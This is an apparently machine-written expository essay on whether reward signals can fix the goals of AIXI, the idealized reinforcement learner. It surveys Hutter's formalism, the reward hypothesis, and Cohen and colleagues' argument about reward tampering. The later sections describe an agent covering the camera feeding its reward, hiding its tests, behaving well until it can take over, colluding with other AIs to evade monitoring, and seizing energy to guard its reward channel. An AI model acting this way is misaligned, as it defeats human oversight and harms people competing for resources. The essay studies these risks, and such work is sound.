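# Can a reward signal fix the goals of a universal reinforcement learner?

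## How does AIXI get its goal?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with agents that learn from reward. Each time the agent acts, the world returns a response and a number, which is the reward. Over many rounds the agent learns which ways of acting bring higher rewards. This appeals to designers because they don't have to spell out how to do the task. A designer who wants a chess player can give the agent a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 the rest of the time, and let it learn the rest.

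AIXI is an idealized reinforcement learner with no practical limits. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter published it in 2000 as a formula for an agent that starts with essentially no knowledge and learns to collect reward in any environment that a computer program could simulate. No machine can run the formula exactly. But because the formula is mathematically precise, we can ask exactly what goal AIXI pursues and whether its designers intended that goal, which is hard to ask of a working system.

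### The box and the camera

Suppose the designers of such an agent have a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 measuring how well the world is going by their standards, and the number is always right. A camera points at the display, software reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that reading as its reward.

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne used a set-up of this kind in 2022. It makes the designers' task easier by assuming that the box measures the right thing perfectly. Nobody knows how to build such a box, and much of the difficulty in giving a machine a goal lies in that measurement. The only remaining problem is how the measurement gets from the display to the agent.

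### Building the agent

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, builds AIXI in stages, starting with an agent that has nothing to learn. In each cycle $k$, the agent takes an action $a_k$ and the environment returns a percept, made up of an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$. In the example, $r_k$ is the camera's reading, and $o_k$ is whatever else the agent's sensors pick up. The string of actions and percepts so far, $a_1 o_1 r_1 a_2 o_2 r_2 \dots$, is the history, which is the only information the agent ever has. Hutter also treats the environment as a program that takes in actions and outputs percepts.

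If the agent knew that program, its problem would be easy in principle. It could work through every possible course of action, add up the rewards each would bring before the end of its lifetime of $m$ cycles, and follow the best one. Hutter says that knowing the environment trivialises everything. If the agent knows only the probabilities with which the environment responds, it takes the action with the highest *expected* total reward, averaged over the percepts that might come back. It has to consider the total over its remaining life, not just the next reward. In a series of chess games that give a reward only for a win, an agent that looked one move ahead would see no reward to aim for on most moves, and would play very badly.

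A real agent knows neither the program nor the probabilities, so it needs some initial beliefs. Hutter takes these from Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 proposed a way to predict any sequence without knowing its source. Solomonoff's method keeps every computable hypothesis and gives each program $q$ the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits. This universal prior rules out no computable environment in advance, but it strongly favours simple ones, since every extra bit halves the weight. The agent then learns by the simplest form of Bayesian updating, in which it drops every program that would have produced a different history from the actual one and keeps the relative weights of the rest. Environments that involve chance need no separate treatment, because each is a mixture of deterministic ones.

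Suppose an agent in its first cycle considers only two programs. Program A, which is 20 bits long, predicts a reading of 0.8 if the agent repairs things and 0.3 if it idles. Program B, which is 22 bits long, predicts 0.5 whatever the agent does. Because A is two bits shorter, it gets four times B's weight, 0.8 compared with 0.2. Looking one cycle ahead, the agent expects $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.74$ from repairing and $0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.34$ from idling, so it repairs. If the reading is then 0.8, program B is ruled out because it predicted 0.5.

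AIXI does the same with all programs at once, and looks ahead to the end of its life. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the whole agent in one line. With $e_i$ as shorthand for the percept $o_i r_i$, it is easier to read as two:

$$w(a_1e_1\dots a_me_m)=\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\dots a_m)\,=\,e_1\dots e_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\;\dots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\Big[\sum_{i=k}^{m}r_i\Big]\,w(a_1e_1\dots a_me_m)$$

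The first line applies the universal prior. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The sum runs over every program $q$ that, given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, would output exactly the percepts $e_1$ to $e_m$, and it adds up their weights $2^{-\ell(q)}$. The result, $w$, measures how plausible those percepts are, given those actions. Different choices of $U$ make different programs short, which can change what AIXI does. The second line chooses the action. Its square bracket contains what the agent cares about, the rewards from the current cycle $k$ to the last cycle $m$. Each $\sum_{e}$ averages over the percepts that might arrive in a cycle, and each $\max_a$ picks the best action for that cycle. The two alternate because the agent sees each cycle's percept before it chooses the next action. The $\arg\max_{a_k}$ returns the action that scores highest,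 and AIXI takes it. The actions and percepts before cycle $k$ have already happened, so the only programs that still count are those that output the past percepts when given the past actions.

*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) gives Solomonoff's main result for a predictor that only observes a sequence. If the sequence comes from any computable probability distribution, the predictor's probabilities for the next item rapidly converge to the true ones. AIXI inherits this strength, but it learns to predict its own percepts. It also explores without being told to, because an action that settles an important uncertainty now tends to raise the total reward later.

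### Four things that "goal" might mean

The word "goal" has more than one meaning in reinforcement learning. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) points out that the standard textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, uses it both for maximising total reward and for ordinary accomplishments such as grasping a spoon or getting to the refrigerator. For AIXI, it helps to distinguish four things.

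The reward signal is the number that arrives. In this cycle it is 0.8, in the next perhaps 0.7.

The reward function is the rule that generates those numbers by assigning a reward to each situation or history. In ordinary practice, the designer writes it. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the user as defining a reward function to encourage the behaviour that the user wants. AIXI never sees this rule. It treats the reward function as part of the unknown environment, and each program $q$ contains a guess about it. Similarly, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent as holding computable reward functions as hypotheses alongside hypotheses about how the world works, with the signal giving it only "partial information about the task".

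An agent's utility function is its rule for scoring a whole history. AIXI's is the sum of rewards received, shown in brackets in the formula. Hutter (2003) calls this sum "utility", but it is only one possible utility function. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) keep AIXI's way of learning and planning but allow other functions of the history to replace the reward sum.

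Last, the intended goal is what the designers wanted when they set this up. In the example, they want things to go well in the world, and the display on the box stands for that.

AIXI can correct mistaken beliefs about the reward function. For example, it may start out believing that idling raises the reward reading and later learn that repairs do. But no evidence could persuade it that high readings are not its goal, because its formula has no way to represent uncertainty about its utility function.

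Once someone has chosen the finite sets of actions and percepts, the machine $U$ and the lifetime $m$, the formula "completely and uniquely defines AIXI's actions", as Hutter puts it. In that sense, AIXI's objective is fully definite. But the formula has no symbol for the box or for the state of the world that the box measures. The symbol $r_k$ stands for whatever number arrives in cycle $k$.

Two worlds could return the same percepts in response to any actions the agent might take, even though the camera points at the display in one and someone has taped a convincing picture over the lens in the other. AIXI behaves identically in both worlds and does equally well by its own measure, even if things are going very well in the first and terribly in the second. In less extreme cases, the agent might find evidence that distinguishes the two, and which one it should then expect to yield more reward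 is a separate question. But the formula alone doesn't favour the display over the picture.

Hutter intended the reward to express the designers' wishes. In 2003 he explained that humans will be part of the agent's environment, and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". Almost a decade later he listed some social questions about a robot with an AIXI brain, including whether it would hack its own reward system and whether it would manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward. He guessed that it probably would not hack its reward system, because doing so would reduce its long-term reward, but he described many of the questions as essentially unexplored.

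### The case for reward

There is a serious argument that reward is a very good way to express goals, and nothing so far shows that it is a poor one. In 2004 Sutton proposed what researchers now call the reward hypothesis, which says that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. If he is right, every goal has a suitable reward function, and a designer who can't find it hasn't thought hard enough about the goal.

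In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out when this is true. They define a goal as a ranking of histories and of lotteries over histories, such as a coin flip between two histories. They prove that a reward function can reproduce the ranking if and only if the ranking obeys five conditions. The first four are John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's axioms for rational preference.

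- *Completeness.* Of any two lotteries, one is better than the other or they are equally good. "I can't compare them" is not an allowed answer.
- *Transitivity.* If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence.* Mixing A and B with the same third lottery C, in the same proportions, never changes which of them comes out ahead.
- *Continuity.* If B lies between A and C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
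- *Temporal γ-indifference.* Putting the same step $t$ in front of both A and B shrinks the gap in value between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$, somewhere from 0 to 1, that depends only on that step.

If $u(h)$ is the value of a history $h$, the fifth condition means that $u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)]$. When a ranking meets all five conditions, its value function has the form $u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$. The value of a history is then the reward for its first step plus the discounted value of the rest, which is the sum of rewards Sutton had in mind. The reward for each step depends only on that step, and reinforcement learning researchers call such a reward "Markov".

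The first four conditions are enough for AIXI, provided a computer could calculate the value $u$ that they guarantee for every history. A designer could then reward the agent at each step by the amount the step has raised that value, $u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$. Over a lifetime, these rewards add up to the value of the whole history minus that of an empty one. Bowling and colleagues mention this construction and its drawback, which is that whoever computes the rewards may need to remember the entire history. An ordinary learning system would struggle with that, but AIXI already allows for environments whose rewards depend on the entire past. As Wyeth and Hutter remark, results on the reward hypothesis usually rest on Markov assumptions that do not apply to universal agents.

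Reward functions still can't express some goals. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) question the completeness axiom. Someone who thinks that happiness and justice have no common measure can't write that view into a reward function, since any reward function will trade one off against the other at some rate. They also note that the independence axiom excludes goals that are sensitive to risk. Bowling and colleagues show with a small worked example that an agent can violate independence and continuity when it must maximise one score while keeping the expected value of another above zero.

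The conditions do exclude some goals, but this is weak grounds for criticizing AIXI, because many goals that designers care about satisfy the conditions or come close enough. We can stipulate that the number on the box is one of them.

David Silver and colleagues went further in "Reward is enough" (2021), where they hypothesised that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. They argue that an agent that has to earn reward in a rich enough world will need to perceive, remember, plan and deal with other agents, so a designer need not build in each ability separately. If they are right, the pursuit of reward can produce a very able agent, which is also roughly what the AIXI formula describes. But we would still know little about what that agent will use its abilities for, beyond getting more reward.

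### Expressing a goal and conveying it

The reward hypothesis is about whether a suitable reward function exists. The designers of the box also need the agent, which receives only readings, to end up pursuing what the function was meant to capture.

The gap appears in Bowling and colleagues' own treatment. They first consider an agent that holds the preferences itself, then the more usual case, in which a designer holds the preferences and a separate agent does the learning. The designer receives their own observations and may see more than the agent does. The preferences and the reward function are both defined over the designer's histories. The theorem still applies, so there is a reward function that ranks the agent's possible policies just as the designer would.

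That function has to give the right number on *every* history, though, including those where something has happened to the camera. If the world is in a bad state and a picture is taped over the lens, the designer's reward function might return 0.1 while the agent receives a reading of 1. The theorem is about the designer's function, but AIXI maximises the sum of the readings, so its actual goal is set by a different reward function, which the camera, software and wires implement together. For AIXI, the "received" signal in Sutton's hypothesis therefore has to mean the reading that reaches the agent.

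A second difficulty would remain even if the camera had never misread the display. A function assigns a number to every possible history, but the agent lives through only one. Similarly, a teacher may be able to mark any essay, but a student who has ten marked essays back still hasn't seen the marking scheme, and many schemes would have produced those ten marks. Maybe the student can work out which scheme is the real one, and maybe a perfect learner could do the same with the box. But showing this would take an argument about evidence, not just a proof that the marking scheme exists.

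### Why study an agent that nobody can build?

Genewein and colleagues, a group at Google DeepMind that includes Hutter, give the most recent case for taking AIXI seriously. One can try to anticipate very capable AI by extrapolating from present systems, though future ones may turn out quite different, or by setting an upper bound on its capability. For the upper bound, they use a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007, which is an agent's average reward across all computable environments and tasks, with simpler ones counting for more. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction, though another agent may well beat it in a particular environment.

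They also see a possible connection with current practice, because training a large model to predict internet text can be seen as a limited approximation to Solomonoff's universal predictor, and adding planning brings the result closer to AIXI. They say such arguments are neither complete nor conclusive, and they grant that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. Wyeth and Hutter add that frontier systems get most of their initial training from predicting the next piece of text, and that reinforcement learning plays an important but secondary role. A result about AIXI is therefore not a prediction of how a trained model will behave.

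An ordinary learning system may pursue the wrong goal because it had too little data or computing power. AIXI has unlimited computing power and, averaged over all computable environments, makes the best possible use of its data. If the rewards still don't determine its goal, a better learner won't fix that.

One flaw in the theory is that AIXI cannot represent itself as part of the world it is trying to predict, because it is uncomputable and all its hypotheses are computable. The box, the display and the camera in the example belong to the environment, so AIXI can still learn what its actions do to them.

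## Can rewards tell an agent what they are rewards for?

Suppose the camera has pointed at the box for a thousand cycles without a fault. Every reward so far has matched the number on the display. Every reward has also matched the number in front of the lens, because the two numbers were always the same. An agent looking back over its history can therefore explain its rewards in two ways. On the distal hypothesis, the reward in each cycle equals the number on the box. On the proximal hypothesis, it equals the number that the camera sees. ("Distal" means far from the agent and "proximal" means near it.)

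The designers want the agent to settle on the distal hypothesis. Since the box is always right, an agent that tries to raise the box's number is trying to make the world better. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that rewards can't lead the agent to this hypothesis, because the agent can never distinguish the reward from what the designers meant it to report.

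Bayes' rule shows why. If $h$ is the history so far,

$$\frac{P(\text{distal}\mid h)}{P(\text{proximal}\mid h)}=\frac{P(h\mid \text{distal})}{P(h\mid \text{proximal})}\times\frac{P(\text{distal})}{P(\text{proximal})}$$

While the box is in the camera's view, both hypotheses give the history the same probability. The first fraction on the right is then 1, so the odds stay the same however many readings AIXI gets. AIXI therefore keeps both hypotheses, and the odds between them depend on how long their programs are.

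Solomonoff's convergence result doesn't help, because it applies to the percepts that actually arrive, and both hypotheses predict those correctly. They differ only in what they predict would happen if the agent did something it hasn't yet done. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, noticed an earlier form of the problem in a setup where a computer stores the rewards an operator gives. The agent might think that its reward is the number the operator gives, or the number the computer has stored. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, a model of either kind can be arbitrarily accurate about everything the agent has seen.

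In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen responds to the suggestion of telling the agent which interpretation of its rewards is right by asking where that sentence would go in the program that selects actions. For AIXI, a typed instruction is just another observation. The agent might understand it perfectly, and might even use it to predict how its designers will react, but it would still maximise the sum of the rewards it receives.

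### Covering the display

The agent can separate the two hypotheses by showing the camera a different number from the one on the box. If the box displays 0.6 and the agent holds a sheet of paper marked 0.9 in front of it, the distal hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.6 and the proximal hypothesis predicts 0.9. The software reads the camera image, so the reward is 0.9 and the agent drops the distal hypothesis.

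The agent hasn't made a mistake here. Cohen says that both hypotheses are equally correct as long as nothing interrupts the channel. Once something does, the distal hypothesis wrongly predicts which number arrives. The designers would like the agent to conclude instead that the paper produced a bad reward, but AIXI has no standard other than reward by which to call a reward bad.

An agent could keep the distal hypothesis by adding an exception, for example that the reward equals the number on the box in every cycle except the 1,001st. The universal prior gives this version some weight, but picking out one cycle from a million takes roughly 20 bits, which cuts the weight by a factor of about a million. The agent can also repeat the test at other times. An exception for every case in which something blocks the lens would restate the proximal hypothesis.

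Cohen mentions a further hypothesis, that the reward equals the number sent down a wire after software has processed the camera's image. An agent could test this against the camera hypothesis by altering the signal in the wire, and the result would favor the wire hypothesis. Every test of this kind favors the later link in the reward channel, because when two links carry different values, the later one determines what the agent receives. So no evidence can count against the claim that rewards are whatever the agent receives, though it can count against the claim that they track the box. I take this to be why Cohen and colleagues say that no observation can refute the idea that what satisfied the designers was the sending of the reward itself.

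The agent may not need to run the test, because an accident could also distinguish the hypotheses. For example, a fly might land on the lens and cause the software to misread an 8 as a 3.

Cohen took the words "distal" and "proximal" from what philosophers call the problem of distal content. When a fly passes a frog, the frog's brain enters a certain state and the frog snaps. We would like to say that this state is about the fly. But the fly affects the brain only through a pattern on the retina, and the brain state correlates with that pattern at least as reliably as with flies. The problem is to explain why the state is about the fly rather than the pattern. One well-known answer appeals to evolution. The frog's ancestors survived because there were flies where they snapped, and the same pattern without a fly would not have fed them.

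The corresponding answer for AIXI would be that the designers installed the camera to convey the number on the box. That may settle what the reward means, but it doesn't affect what the agent does, because the designers' purpose isn't a term in the formula. AIXI also gets its full reward when a sheet of paper fools it, whereas a frog that snaps at a lead pellet goes hungry.

### What kind of agent would run the test?

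Many reinforcement learners would never hold up the paper, and Cohen doesn't claim otherwise. His argument needs six assumptions, and he describes it as moving our uncertainty about the future into those assumptions. The first four imply that the agent would run the test.

First, the agent must form hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would. Otherwise the question of box or camera never comes up. Cohen asks us to imagine an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty rounds of each. To score well, it has to spend the first few rounds guessing what earns points and checking its guesses. He thinks many valuable real-world jobs are like this. The assumption could fail for a narrow task that the agent can do well out of habit. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, has also argued that trained agents may not aim at reward at all. AIXI meets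 the assumption by construction, since it considers every computable hypothesis.

The second assumption is that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty and so understands the value of information. If it thinks one hypothesis is a billion times more likely than the other and cares only about its next five rewards, it shouldn't bother with a test. If the hypotheses are about equally plausible, the test takes little effort, and the agent has a long time ahead of it, it obviously should. AIXI reasons this way automatically. Cohen still lists this as an assumption because he has designed a pessimistic agent that violates it.

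Third, the agent must not begin with an overwhelming bias towards the distal hypothesis. For AIXI, this bias depends on the lengths of programs. A program that describes a world with boxes, cameras and people in it will be enormously long, but the distal and proximal versions can share nearly all of their code. They differ in which number from the simulated world they output as the agent's reward. Cohen makes a similar point about advanced agents in general. An agent that has to understand cameras and computers to do its job needs little more to represent the idea that reward depends on what the camera sees. It isn't obvious to me which version would be shorter, but the assumption requires only that the proximal one isn't vastly longer.

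Finally, the test must risk little reward, and a test with a sheet of paper does. If the distal hypothesis is true, the rewards will keep matching the box behind the paper, and the agent will lose only time and effort. If the proximal hypothesis is true, a high number on the paper will raise the reward at once. The largest risk is probably the reaction of anyone who sees the test, which gives the agent a reason to be discreet. The assumption that the test risks little reward can fail for an agent with very few actions to choose from, or for a myopic agent that cares only about the next few rewards, since even a brief test uses up much of the time it cares about.

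### How long before a test pays?

Whether the test is worthwhile for the agent depends on how strongly it is biased against the proximal hypothesis, how much it would lose by running the test, and how much time it has left. The numbers below are invented for illustration and don't come from Cohen's work.

Suppose the proximal program is $d$ bits longer than the distal one. If these are the only two hypotheses, the proximal one has probability $1/(1+2^d)$. A test costs $c$ units of reward. If the proximal hypothesis turns out to be true, the agent takes control of what the camera sees and gains $g$ extra reward in each of its remaining $n$ steps. If it turns out to be false, the agent loses $c$ and carries on as before. Testing is worthwhile when

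$$\frac{g\,n}{1+2^{d}}>c,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad n>\frac{c\,(1+2^{d})}{g}$$

Suppose the agent loses one unit of reward by running the test, and control raises the reading from 0.6 to 1, a gain of 0.4 per step. If the proximal program is 10 bits longer, the odds on it are 1 to 1,024, and the expected gain makes up for that loss after about 2,600 steps. An agent that takes one step per second would reach that point in about 43 minutes.

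| Extra length of the proximal program | Odds on the proximal hypothesis | Steps before the test pays | At one step per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 1 to 1 | 5 | 5 seconds |
| 10 bits | 1 to 1,024 | about 2,600 | 43 minutes |
| 20 bits | 1 to about 1 million | about 2.6 million | 30 days |
| 30 bits | 1 to about 1.1 billion | about 2.7 billion | 85 years |
| 50 bits | 1 to about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | about 2.8 × 10¹⁵ | 89 million years |

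Odds of a thousand to one against the proximal hypothesis barely protect the designers, because the agent loses reward on the test only once and collects the gain for the rest of its life. But each extra bit in the gap between the program lengths doubles the wait, so a fairly modest gap puts the test off forever in practice. The calculation also assumes that the agent is certain to gain control, which favours the agent. If it had only a one per cent chance of gaining control, the wait would be a hundred times longer.

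This explains why Cohen exempts a chess player that has only ever seen chessboards and can only make chess moves. Its distal hypothesis is that it gets a reward for winning, which takes little more than the rules of the game to describe. Its proximal hypothesis is that a computer on some planet is simulating a game of chess, and that a reward arrives when the computer records a win. Describing all that would surely take far more than 50 extra bits. Such an agent could be perfectly rational, and fully understand the value of information, and still do nothing but play chess. It would also struggle to test which hypothesis is true. Cohen's best suggestion is that it might somehow use its pawn moves to send a message to the people watching.

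The chess agent is exempt because, in its setting, the simplest explanation of the rewards happens to be the one its designers intended. The same learner would lose that exemption if it could see the room and had a job that required it to understand computers, because it would have to describe the planet anyway. The gap in complexity between the intended explanation and its rival would then shrink to the difference between specifying two places in that description.

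In principle, other designers could deliberately choose a universal machine on which the distal hypothesis is very short, instead of relying on luck. But to do that they would have to specify in code which feature of the world the reward is supposed to track, and people use rewards largely because they don't know how to write that code.

### From tampering to power

So far, the agent has learned that it can raise its reward with a sheet of paper. The designers have lost a useful machine, but this doesn't sound dangerous.

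The designers would take the paper down, and they might also switch the agent off. An agent that plans for high readings over a long future therefore has a reason to make sure that nobody can interfere. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues made this argument briefly for AIXI. One of the computable hypotheses is that rewards depend on which key someone presses on a certain computer. Since this hypothesis is true, AIXI will probably come to believe it. If there is then some way to take over the world and control that key, AIXI will find it and carry it out. The later argument explains how an agent whose history fits two hypotheses equally well could arrive at the one that makes tampering attractive.

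The argument also needs two more assumptions. One is that some course of action would give the agent lasting control. Cohen thinks this is probable for any agent with a rich enough set of actions, and that a sufficiently advanced agent would be likely to find it. The assumption could fail if the designers severely restrict the agent's actions, or if the world doesn't contain such an opportunity. One of the podcast's hosts pointed out that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed. Cohen agreed that it is very hard.

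The other assumption is that a sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one, here the people who want to stop it, in a game that it is possible to win. Cohen describes the game as a contest over energy. The agent would like to use all of it to build a fortress around its reward channel, and we would like to keep some for growing food. The assumption fails if the agent isn't far enough ahead of us. Cohen doubts that even a milder version of the argument holds then, because we will shut off an agent that can't take over as soon as it does anything that looks bad, which makes tampering a poor way to collect reward. I think this concession is important but not entirely comforting, because it suggests that an agent that would tamper if it could get away with it may behave impeccably until it can.

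Rewards in the example never exceed 1, but Cohen argues that even an agent with a steady supply of 1s would seek more energy, because it can always make the supply a little safer. If it can raise the probability of keeping maximal reward for the next million years from $1-10^{-6}$ to $1-10^{-7}$, it will. Suppose the agent takes one step per second and would lose everything if its defences failed. A million years contains about $3.2\times10^{13}$ steps, so the improvement adds about 28 million units to its expected reward. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a version of the argument for general readers, lists asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans among the things that might damage the camera, and concludes that we would end up competing with the agent for every joule of usable energy on Earth.

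The host doubts that an agent would go to such lengths when it could more easily break into its own computer and set the reward to 1. Cohen agrees that this might be easier but says the agent would also have to secure the computer, because otherwise someone could turn it off the next day. He adds that an agent already doing well would be wary of tinkering with its own hardware, as most people would be wary of operating on their own brains.

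I think that last point also gives the agent a reason not to fight humanity, since it has never tried that before either and might lose. If nobody is threatening its camera, it could reasonably decide not to start a fight. So one can accept that the agent would cover the display and remain unsure that it would take every joule, because the second claim depends much more heavily on the assumptions about control and winning.

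The other host asked whether the argument needed the proximal hypothesis, since any agent with a long-term goal has reason to worry about interference. Cohen granted that an agent convinced of the distal hypothesis might also seek power, to make sure the number on the box stays high. But because the box is always right about how well things are going, whatever the agent did with that power would by definition be good. If the rewards instead came from a person reporting their satisfaction, an agent that believed the distal hypothesis might hold back, because a takeover could leave that person dissatisfied. A long-term goal gives an agent a reason to want power under either hypothesis, but the hypothesis determines what the agent would use that power for.

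Cohen thinks that other AI systems couldn't be relied on to keep such an agent in check, because they would have the same weakness. If they are reinforcement learners too, they would also take control of their own rewards if they could, and a more advanced agent could offer to arrange this for all of them if they don't raise the alarm. Designers might instead reward one system for thwarting another. Cohen compares this to having two people shoot basketballs from opposite sides of the court and hoping that the balls collide above the basket every time, when a slip by either player would let someone score.

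### Buttons and locks

The designers might try to rule out the proximal hypothesis before the agent tests it. One of the hosts suggested putting a sheet of paper in front of the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards aren't real. If the designers do this by pressing a button that marks a reward as invalid, the agent can still hold a slightly longer version of the proximal hypothesis, according to Cohen. In this version, the reward equals what the camera records as long as nobody has pressed the button.

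How much this helps depends on what the agent receives when someone does press it. AIXI gets a reward in every cycle, so the designers have to send something. If they send 0, the distal and camera hypotheses both need the same extra clause, and the gap between them stays the same. If an operator types in the true number from the box, the distal hypothesis needs no change, but the camera hypothesis needs an extra clause to account for the typing. Cohen thinks similar tricks might widen the gap as far as the designers like, and he would be interested to see people find out whether they do. In the illustration, widening the gap by ten bits would lengthen the wait from 43 minutes to a month.

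I suspect the gain is smaller than it looks, because the camera is only one point in the channel. The number the operator types also travels down the wire. The hypothesis that the reward is whatever comes down the wire needs no exception to account for the button, however many times the designers press it.

*The Problem with AIXI* considers what happens when nobody is near the button. It is a mock dialogue between "Rob", who speaks for the author and for the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and "Xia", an invented defender of AIXI. Xia proposes to keep an AIXI robot away from cliffs by punishing it whenever it gets close. Rob replies that the robot will notice the operator's hands moving towards the punishment button each time. It will suspect that the punishments will stop when the hands are gone, and a good Bayesian would test that when it got the chance. A button that cancels rewards has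 the same problem, because the agent learns what happens when someone sees the paper but can still wonder what would happen if nobody did.

The designers could also protect the equipment with tamper-proof wires and a metal cage. Cohen replies that his argument already assumes interference is very hard, since the agent would have to take over the world to make its reward secure. Better locks make a test harder and lower the chance of gaining control, but they don't give the agent any evidence for the distal hypothesis. In the illustration, the wait grows only in proportion to the test's difficulty, so making the test a thousand times harder has about the same effect as adding ten bits to the proximal program.

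If the locks were perfect, so that no action could ever make the box and the camera disagree, the two hypotheses would recommend the same actions and the designers would have nothing to fear. But the agent would also have to believe that the locks were perfect, and it might not, even if they were. Cohen and colleagues met this difficulty in their 2021 design, in which an agent shares a sealed room with an operator and cares only about the rewards it gets before the door opens. Those rewards are settled by the time the agent can affect the outside world, so nothing it does there should change them. However, Cohen and colleagues admit that the rewards are recorded in silicon, "a famously mutable substrate". The agent might wonder whether it could trick the operator into starting some process outside that would later alter the computer's memory.

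### An agent that leaves itself out of the picture

AIXI cannot represent itself, which suggests another way to avoid the problem. An agent that does not know it is a machine in a room may seem unlikely to discover that its rewards arrive through a wire in that room.

*The Problem with AIXI* gives the fullest account of this blind spot. AIXI models itself as exchanging only actions and percepts with the world, and none of its hypotheses makes its future behaviour depend on a physical object that could break. An AIXI robot might therefore drop an anvil on its own head to see what happens. The paper also grants that AIXI can correctly predict the output of a sensor pointed at its own memory. But AIXI can't recognize that a change to that memory would change AIXI itself.

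The reward channel is part of the environment, so AIXI can still model it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating him. Such a player can still discover a bug that increases his score without having a theory of his own brain.

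Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct way of removing the distinction between actions and percepts. Their "joint AIXI" applies the universal prior to a single sequence containing both, as though its own choices were part of the output of the world's program, instead of taking its actions as given and predicting the percepts that follow. They then consider about the simplest possible environment, in which the agent sends a 0 or a 1 in each cycle and receives the same digit as its reward.

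Joint AIXI can fail to learn even this. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability it assigns to the correct sequence of rewards falls to zero. Under ordinary AIXI's beliefs, that probability never drops below some fixed positive amount, because the program that copies the action has positive weight from the start. Wyeth and Hutter choose the actions adversarially in their proof, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself. A partial repair is to rescale the probabilities that joint AIXI gives to the possible next symbols, which can add up to less than 1, so that they add up to exactly 1. Its predictions then converge on the truth in any deterministic computable environment, whatever actions it takes. It is an open problem whether anything similar holds in environments that involve chance.

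More elaborate designs do better. Reflective AIXI uses a special kind of oracle to enlarge its set of hypotheses until the agent is no harder to compute than the environments it considers. Wyeth and Hutter say that this neatly resolves the problems they found, though the agent still needs unlimited computing power. Self-AIXI, which is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment, can use the same technique.

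These results describe a drawback of treating one's own actions as something to predict. They give no reason to think that AIXI would fail to learn how a camera works. The simple environment in the proof is a small model of an agent that controls its own reward channel, since the agent receives whatever reward it sends. Ordinary AIXI learns this environment without difficulty.

The blind spot does matter for the step from tampering to power. Cohen's agent protects itself because it expects no more reward once somebody switches it off. AIXI may not expect that. It can predict that people will take the paper down or unplug the camera and low readings will follow, so it has reason to guard the camera. But it might leave its own processor unguarded, because it doesn't know that anything depends on the processor. An agent with a more accurate picture of itself would presumably guard both.

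## Do the same rewards always produce the same behaviour?

Even if nobody ever tampers with the camera, two AIXI agents in identical rooms, with the same box and the same rewards available for the same actions, could behave differently. One might spend all its time repairing things while the other does nothing. Whoever builds an agent has to choose the universal machine $U$ that sets its initial beliefs and decide how it should treat hypotheses that stop making predictions, and the reward signal doesn't determine either choice.

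### Choosing the machine

The universal prior favours short programs, and the choice of universal machine determines which programs are short. A universal machine is much like a programming language. A task that takes one line in one language may take pages in another, and a contrived language could have a one-letter command for a bizarre task.

The choice of universal machine hardly matters for a predictor. Any universal machine can imitate any other by running a translator, so changing machines lengthens the shortest program for a sequence by at most the translator's length. When Solomonoff's method predicts a deterministic computable sequence, the length of that program limits the number of mistakes. A new machine therefore raises the limit by at most a fixed amount, however long the sequence runs. Theorists call results of this kind invariance theorems.

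*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that no such theorem can hold for AIXI. A predictor that guesses wrongly sees the right answer a moment later, but an agent sees only what follows from the action it took. If it wrongly believes that another action would be disastrous, it will avoid that action and never learn that the belief was wrong.

### Afraid to do anything else

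Their proof starts from a policy, which is a rule that picks an action for every history. Any policy that a computer can carry out will do, including "always idle". Let $\xi$ stand for AIXI's ordinary beliefs, the weighted mixture of all computable environments. Now define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly as $\xi$ predicts for as long as the agent idles. The first time the agent does anything else, the reward drops to 0 and stays there forever, an outcome that Leike and Hutter call hell. They mix the two:

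$$\xi'=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. Every computable environment still has some weight, so $\xi'$ is a universal prior. Leike and Hutter call it the dogmatic prior.

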